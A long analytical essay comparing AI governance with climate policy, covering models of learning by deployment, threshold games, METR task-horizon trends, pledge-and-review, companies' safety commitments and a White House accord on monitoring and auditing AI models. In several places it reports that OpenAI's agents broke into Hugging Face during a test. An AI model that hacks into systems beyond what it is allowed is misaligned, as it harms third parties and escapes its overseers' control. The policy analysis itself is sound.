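Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, does damage of 100 in each period if it is harmful, and nobody discounts. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 10 per cent. If use reveals the harm and society can then stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 18 per cent. (Gans's printed formula gives 22 per cent, but it has a minus sign where his derivation requires a plus.)

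Gans mainly has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Laboratory tests of what a chatbot says can't show how a generation of students will respond to having one. His argument is convincing for accumulative risks like these, as long as a government really would withdraw a product that millions of people use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch, so it is too late to introduce chatbots slowly.

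A small trial might reveal as much with less danger, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Their value depends on how reliably they reveal the harm. In the opening example, a permanent trial in a tenth of the economy that always revealed the harm would be worth 7, almost as much as learning by waiting. But in Gans's model, a trial in a tenth of the economy detects the harm only a tenth of the time. Under that assumption, no trial of any size would be worth running in the example.

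Learning by doing is a flawed way to handle decisive risk, because nobody would survive to apply the lesson. Laboratory tests are the alternative, but they can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster or slower depending on the evidence that arrives. In their model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, its caution also benefits society. However, the regulator must be able to see how far the company has scaled up, and the model does not include foreign rivals, which the cap would not bind.

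### Catastrophes with a known threshold

Free-riding is less of a problem when everyone knows exactly where disaster begins. For example, ten countries might need to contribute a total of 100 units of effort to avoid a catastrophe that would do each of them damage equal to 15 units. If the other nine have each contributed 10, the last country will contribute the remaining 10 to avoid losing 15.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150. One more unit of effort then reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That is worth 0.15 to the country that makes the effort and 1.5 to all ten together, so each country prefers to leave the effort to the others, and they are back in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

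*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this logic with groups playing for money. When players knew the threshold for catastrophe, fear of crossing it made collective action "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a similar game that other researchers have used. Six players receive $40 each and can contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than $120 in total, everyone loses 90 per cent of what they have left. An equal share is $20, which leaves a player with $20 if the group succeeds. A player who contributes nothing to a group that fails keeps $4.

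In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when players knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and worst when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better if members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

Moderate uncertainty may do little harm. In the ten-country example, each country still has a reason to contribute if the possible thresholds span less than 15 units. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that players' behaviour changed sharply around it. Scientific research could therefore make a large difference to cooperation, but only if it narrows the range of possible thresholds enough.

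Climate scientists have at least agreed on what to measure. In a 2022 assessment, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the Greenland ice sheet would begin an irreversible collapse at about 1.5 degrees of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3 degrees. Governments negotiated their own target of 2 degrees, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) trace to the Copenhagen Accord, but no known physical threshold lies exactly there.

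For AI, nobody knows whether there is a threshold, where it might be or even what quantity to measure, so AI most resembles the version of the game in which players did worst. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, but this too is an administrative cutoff, and a better training method could produce a more dangerous model with less compute.

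A larger loss could partly offset this. If each of the ten countries stood to lose 150 instead of 15 in the catastrophe, one more unit of effort would be worth 1.5 to the country that made it, and each would contribute despite the wide range. Jones's valuations suggest that a government might see extinction caused by AI as a loss this large, if it believed the risk estimates.

But these games add up everyone's effort, whereas a single developer might cross an AI threshold alone. If developers knew exactly where the threshold was, none would have a reason to cross it. When they don't know, each step brings a guaranteed gain and only a small additional chance of disaster, and a developer that has taken ten steps safely may feel safe taking another.

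### The cost of delay

Delay also causes irreversible harm. People die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, which is why an early launch can be the better choice in Bostrom's model even at a high risk. Climate policy faces a similar objection, since people in poor countries can suffer lasting harm from going without cheap energy.

Option value already allows for this. In the opening example, a government that waits gives up the first period's yield for good. If counting the lives lost to delay raises that yield from 10 to 30, the government should deploy at once. The objection is therefore about the size of the numbers, and it is strongest where AI has large, proven benefits and little chance of causing permanent harm. A tool for reading medical scans may well meet these conditions. A much more capable general agent might bring larger benefits, but nobody can say with confidence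 that any harm from it would be limited.

How much the delay achieves also matters. The economist Li Gan (2026) tries to calculate this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He models the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms the top human experts at almost everything. His numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks this period would last 18 months at full speed and illustrates the danger with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

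In Gan's model, a regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1 per cent a month and that development will finish no more than 12 months late. The delay is capped at 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the final AI model's risk would be about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit would take about 17 of the 30 available months, with all of the developer's compute devoted to safety research. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

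The best time for this research may be at the start. In Gan's scenario, available compute quadruples each year, so a developer that spends the first year on safety can then begin its original development schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety work.

If safety research is only just productive enough for a policy of this kind to keep both promises, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the smallest loss under such a policy is only 4.1 per cent. This is a good trade-off, but it depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

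Gan treats the rival only as a deadline. If a rival might deploy first, waiting may not keep the option open. Suppose that, in the opening example, a rival's deployment would expose everyone to the same 20 per cent chance of losing 100. If r is the probability that the rival deploys during the wait, waiting is worth 8 − 20r and deploying now is still worth −2, so waiting is better only if r is below one half.

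## The speed of the technology and the speed of institutions

Waiting for better evidence about AI helps only if governments can act on it before it goes out of date. In climate policy they usually could, because the problem changed slowly. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by about 13 per cent between 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report, and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments wasted much of that time, but a three-year-old climate report still described the problem they faced. By contrast, hardly anyone still uses the AI models described in a report of that age.

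### Two timelines

| Years from the start | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1990: first IPCC report | 2023: first AI safety summit, in Britain |
| 1 | 1991: treaty negotiations begin | 2024: Seoul summit; the EU AI Act enters into force |
| 2 | 1992: governments sign the UN climate convention | 2025: first full International AI Safety Report; Paris summit; the UN creates a scientific panel on AI |
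| 3 | 1993: enough countries ratify the convention for it to take effect in 1994 | 2026: the UN panel's first report; first UN dialogue on AI governance; the United States and China agree to hold talks |
| 7 | 1997: the Kyoto Protocol sets binding targets for industrialised countries | |
| 15 | 2005: the Kyoto Protocol takes effect | |
| 25 | 2015: Paris Agreement | |

AI governance is only slightly behind where climate policy was at the same age. More than 150 governments signed the climate convention within two years of the first IPCC report, but the convention set no binding limits on emissions. By December 2026, no global treaty limited AI development, and most of the steps in the AI column were meetings and reports. The main exception is the EU AI Act, which took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's requirements.

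The AI talks have also changed direction. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) compares statements by two American vice presidents. In 2023, Kamala Harris promised to address every kind of AI risk, including threats to humanity as a whole. Fifteen months later in Paris, J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety.

### Task horizons and doubling times

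METR measures a model's capability by its task horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour task horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

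*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the task horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates for recent years show faster growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of about four months for software since 2024, and two to six months across software, science questions and mathematics contests. The writer Dror Poleg reports METR's fitted figures as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

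These differences matter a great deal over the time it takes to pass a law. The EU AI Act took 39 months, enough for about 5.6 doublings at seven months each, or roughly a 48-fold increase.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 39 months | Growth of the task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.6 | 48-fold |
| 188 days | 6.3 | 80-fold |
| 129 days | 9.2 | 590-fold |
| 4 months | 9.75 | 860-fold |
| 89 days | 13.3 | 10,000-fold |

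The most recent measurements are also the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had by May 2026. In March 2026, it described a correction that had lowered recent models' results by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on older ones. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, so METR estimated how long the rest would take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

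The trend seems more reliable than the individual values. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the task horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

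### From test scores to real work and danger

A tenfold increase in the task horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models may have seemed to improve unusually fast while their horizons were in this easier range, but this cannot explain how much their horizons have grown since then.

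METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and says the times for humans to complete them come from a very small and biased sample. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, agreed that people often overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support.

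AI models do less well on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster.

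A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmark, real work would be about 20 months behind. Naam finds that real work is improving more slowly, so the gap is growing. But this gap is measured at 80 per cent success. OpenAI reports that its agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours (35 per cent) than in March on tasks half as long (23 per cent). At these lower success rates, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, unless researchers had started to give the agents easier work.

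In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

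None of these figures measures danger. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming carbon dioxide will cause, and the IPCC estimates that doubling its concentration would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees in the long run. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating danger from a model's task horizon. A model that can do 12 hours of programming may be harmless if its developer controls it well, and a weaker one may help someone build a weapon.

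Incident counts measure harm more directly, and they have grown more slowly. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites an increase in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, a doubling roughly every 14 months. But these counts depend heavily on press coverage and cannot include catastrophes that have not yet happened.

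### When AI speeds up AI research

Institutions may have even less time if developers can use AI to build better AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much this was happening. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. At twice the earlier pace, models would improve as much during the making of a 39-month law as they used to in six and a half years.

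Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident faster growth in compute does not explain it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that auditors still depend on company policy for access. A government trying to determine how quickly it had to act would face the same difficulty.

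### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

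Suppose a technology's harm becomes clear after five years, and after 15 years the technology is too entrenched to change easily. A government then has ten years to act, so a law that takes 39 months to enact is in time. If the technology develops and spreads five times as fast, the harm becomes clear after one year and the technology is entrenched after three, so the same law comes more than a year too late.

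Some harms take years to become clear, however fast the technology spreads. Nobody can find out in one year what ten years of using chatbots does to a child. If people need five years to recognise a harm but the technology is entrenched after three, it will already be hard to change by the time a government knows enough to act.

Climate policy had this problem from the beginning, since the world depended on fossil fuels long before 1990. AI governance has an advantage because developers replace their models every few months, so a rule that comes too late for one model can still apply to the next.

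Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later. For AI, this supports rules that a regulator can revise quickly. The European Commission, for example, can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law.

### Scientific advice

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to eight years. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly in three working groups and seek reasoned agreement rather than voting. If they cannot agree, as Bommasani explains, the report describes the uncertainty in standard terms that each correspond to a range of probabilities. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This takes time and can weaken the wording, but governments find it awkward to dismiss findings that their own delegates have approved.

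Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit and received the first full edition in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a group of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts decided the content without line-by-line approval from governments. They could also use work that had not been peer-reviewed, which matters when much of the relevant research is only months old. Because even a yearly report proved too slow, the team published two shorter updates in late 2025.

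The United Nations has also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all five UN regions. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than a year after the General Assembly agreed to set it up. According to Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate*, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with capabilities, and that nobody could yet guarantee that the most advanced systems would follow instructions.

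These bodies are much faster than the IPCC, and they need to be. If the task horizon doubles every four months, a six-year assessment cycle would span 18 doublings, while a yearly report spans three, an eightfold increase. Bommasani complains that these bodies still do not build consensus. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available summary of the evidence, but wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to organise a process through which researchers could reach agreement. That might settle some disputes, but unlike climate scientists, who can make their own measurements, AI researchers often need data that only the companies have, and a better process would not give them access to it or to the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

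Savage Minds doubts that such reports achieve anything. Global emissions are now more than 50% higher than when the IPCC first reported, even though its science is excellent. The article concludes that reformers should win office themselves instead of trying to influence people in power.

We cannot tell from the rise in emissions how much higher they would have been without the IPCC. A better reply is that scientific reports worked well for the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol requires expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. Its members can then tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all members without further ratification. They used this power several times in the 1990s.

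The objection is partly right, since evidence needs a body with the authority to act on it. But that body also needs the evidence to know which limits to tighten. So far, the AI reports have no such body to act on them. The UN panel's findings went to a meeting in Geneva that had no power to restrict anything.

### AI as a normal technology

Institutions may not have to keep up with the models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, getting people to use those products, and reorganising work around them. Better methods can arrive quickly, but the later stages depend on how fast people and organisations change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor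 expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the economic and social effects of AI will unfold over decades, and governments will have time to learn from the early ones. They want governments to use that time to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from damage, whichever model causes it. This includes better computer security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, because this would concentrate power and leave society badly exposed if the restriction failed. They also consider catastrophic misalignment too speculative to justify drastic measures.

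Adoption figures support much of this. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, the share would reach about 42 per cent after another 39 months, the time it took to pass the EU AI Act. Adoption would not quite double in that period, while the task horizon would grow at least 48-fold on METR's trends.

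Using AI is also easier than profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings did not rise.

Consumers have adopted AI faster. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. But opening a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about organisational change.

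Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with accumulative risk, which depends on how widely people use AI. It helps less with decisive risk, because a model can do harm before it spreads through the economy. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, came from a test of an unreleased model. The people who build AI are also among its quickest adopters. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September.

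Narayanan and Kapoor's view could still hold inside these companies if AI research has bottlenecks of its own. OpenAI says that humans remain central to its research, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

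Resilience would be useful whoever is right. Like adaptation in climate policy, such as building sea walls, it largely avoids free-riding because whoever pays for it benefits directly. A hospital that secures its computers protects itself, whatever other hospitals or countries do. But securing thousands of hospitals could easily take longer than the EU took to pass the AI Act, and the models available to attackers would keep improving in the meantime.

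## Pledge-and-review

A country or company that holds back usually wants to know what others will do, whereas a hospital can secure its computers without anyone else's agreement. Pledge-and-review is the least demanding way for parties to learn each other's plans. Each party sets its own commitment and reports on it, and the others compare and comment. The Paris Agreement works this way, and the safety promises of AI companies follow the same model more loosely.

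The treaty text, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* (the UNFCCC is the UN climate convention), creates a repeating cycle:

1. Every five years, each government submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which goes into a public registry.
2. The government regularly reports its emissions, using common methods, and its progress towards the pledge.
3. Technical experts review the report and identify areas for improvement. Other governments then discuss the country's progress.
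4. Every five years, starting in 2023, all governments together assess whether their combined efforts are enough. This is the global stocktake.
5. Each government uses the result to prepare its next pledge, which should go further than the last.

Governments have to make pledges under the Paris Agreement, but a legal note from the United Nations confirms that they have no obligation to achieve their targets. The committee that promotes compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". After three years in the Agreement, a government can leave on one year's notice. Tol (2016) points out in *The Structure of the Climate Debate* that the treaty also doesn't specify how much stronger each new pledge has to be.

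### What is supposed to make it work

Without penalties, the system relies on reputation, reciprocity and learning. A government may keep its word to avoid embarrassment in front of voters and other governments. It may do more if the reports show its trading partners are doing their share, because its industries then lose less business abroad. It can also copy policies that have worked elsewhere.

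Tol welcomed the Paris system because governments already provide other global public goods, such as peacekeeping and epidemic response, by pledging what they can spare and adjusting the total later. He calls this messy and often inadequate, but thinks it works better than the twenty years of climate negotiations before Paris. However, a shortage of doctors in an epidemic becomes obvious within weeks, while the effects of a weak climate pledge take decades to appear. Tol also regards climate change as a relatively small problem, so a system that only partly works satisfies him more easily than it would someone who fears a catastrophe.

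### The record since 2015

In December 2015, the research group Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6 degrees of warming by 2100 under the policies of the time, and 2.7 degrees if governments kept the pledges they had made for Paris. The group's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 degrees under current policies. Allowing for changes in method, current policies roughly match the 2015 pledges. Governments' pledges for the next decade are hardly more ambitious, since keeping all of them would lead to 2.6 degrees.

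| Assumption | UN Environment Programme (UNEP), October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Governments also keep their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Governments also reach their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 1.9 to 2.1°C, depending on which targets count |

The Paris cycle did not cause all of the improvement since 2015. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, notes that solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Some of that growth would have happened without a treaty. The summary also reports evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without the Paris Agreement.

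Most governments missed the 10 February 2025 deadline for their 2035 climate pledges. Carbon Brief counted only 13 of 195 parties that met it. By the end of September 2025, 60 had submitted or announced a pledge, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025). The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) reports 127 new pledges covering 154 parties by 31 August 2026.

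The pledges are also much too weak. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes the latest UN Emissions Gap Report, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C even on the most ambitious remaining path. That path would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges, if fully implemented, would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent.

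The gap between pledges and policies appears to have narrowed, but mainly because the United States left the Agreement in January 2026 and UNEP removed its pledge from the calculation. The remaining members look more reliable because the United States, which was breaking its pledge, is no longer counted. Other yearly changes also partly reflect accounting. A third of the improvement UNEP reported in 2025 came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The 2026 outlook was worse again because of the American withdrawal and higher estimates of past emissions, as a co-author of the report explained in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

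In November 2026, governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, their annual climate conference. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that negotiations ran almost 50 hours over and ended without an overall agreement. The last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 degrees but didn't mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected. Separate talks on cutting emissions failed after Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed the text, according to a Delhi think tank cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

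Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that the conference did adopt 46 narrower decisions on subjects such as finance and carbon markets. The national pledges also remain in place because they never depended on a collective text, which is an advantage of letting each country set its own commitment. The disadvantage is that governments need consensus to collectively judge those commitments, so a few governments can block a judgement.

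### A laboratory test

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether review changes behaviour. They put 195 German students into groups of five. Each player received 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, everyone lost €20. Each chip after the fiftieth reduced the chance of this loss by 2 percentage points.

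After the fiftieth chip, each €1 chip contributed was worth €0.45 to each player and €2.25 to the group. So a selfish player would keep the chip, although the group would gain if everyone contributed.

The groups chose a target. Each player then made a non-binding pledge and contributed in two stages. Everyone could see everyone else's choices. In some groups, players also graded one another after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end.

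With or without grading, average pledges were below the target and average contributions were below the pledges. Grading raised the pledges, but its effect on contributions was smaller and less certain. That effect was largest when the grades came at the end. Contributions were then 19 per cent higher than without grading, and the average chance of the loss fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Even if grading had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in nine. If the effect was real, it came from players knowing that the others would judge them, since they received their grades too late to change anything.

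Before anyone contributed, players who pledged generously got good grades. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged generously got lower grades, because the others could see that they had broken their promises.

Reciprocity had a stronger effect than grades. Players contributed about 0.8 more chips for each additional chip they expected the others to contribute on average. They also reduced their second contribution after seeing someone free-ride in the first stage. One or two free-riders were usually enough to ruin a group's result.

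The students played for real only once, among strangers, so they had no lasting reputations to protect. Governments do have reputations to protect, but the students had perfect information and could count every contribution in chips. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm and recommend combining it with other measures.

### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments had few deadlines and no designated reviewer.

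The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were closer to the Paris model, because each company chose its own limits, as countries do in their climate pledges. Sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

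*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rely on what companies disclose, so a company with good security that says nothing about it would also get zero.

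*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. Measured against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, the frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would score only 52 per cent. Most of the frameworks didn't quantify the risk the company would accept or specify the capability at which it would stop development.

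The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies in December 2025. The best overall grade was C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring compliance. Stelling and colleagues measure the quality of the promises, so a company that perfectly kept a weak promise could still score badly with them. None of these reviewers has official standing, and a low score has no formal consequences. In 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety document on it. Google denied the accusation, and no body existed to decide who was right.

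### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and other companies adopted similar frameworks. The policy defined AI safety levels, modelled on those of biology laboratories. Once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, it needed the safeguards of the next level. Anthropic promised to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. The promise had an exception for an emergency in which a reckless rival made restraint pointless, but otherwise didn't depend on what competitors did.

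Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was clearly ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

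Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the highest levels, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone.

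Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, approved of the emphasis on public risk reports and found the change understandable. But he took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Another objection is that the original promise mattered only for the time when it would be hard to keep. If Anthropic could withdraw it as that time approached, competitors and governments have less reason to rely on similar promises from anyone. Anthropic can reply that a conditional promise it means to keep is better than an unconditional one it would eventually break. This reply is partly persuasive, but the new condition depends largely on the company's own judgement of its lead and of the risk, which outsiders can't easily check.

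OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies now behave like Barrett and Dannenberg's players, whose contributions depended on what they expected from others. Governments seem to do this less in climate policy, where Aklin and Mildenberger found that they acted largely regardless of what other countries did. Reciprocity may therefore matter more for AI than for climate. It could support a general agreement to hold back, but it also lets one careless developer weaken the others' commitments.

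### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page document, which contains four layers of control:

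- internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the controls and receives reports

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves.

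Two auditors have asked for rules on their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network opinion piece, argues that the public and careful auditors both need protection from auditors who do poor work and undercut the rest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but evidence from pollution control supports the concern.

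In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report illegal emissions as legal, and their factories reduced pollution.

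Under the Accord, each AI company can choose and pay its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. The White House task force has since told developers to hire auditors by the end of December, but a deadline alone wouldn't make the auditors more independent. AI auditors also have a harder job than the factory auditors, because in Gujarat a second inspector could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit.

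### The two systems compared

| Part of the system | Paris Agreement | Voluntary AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
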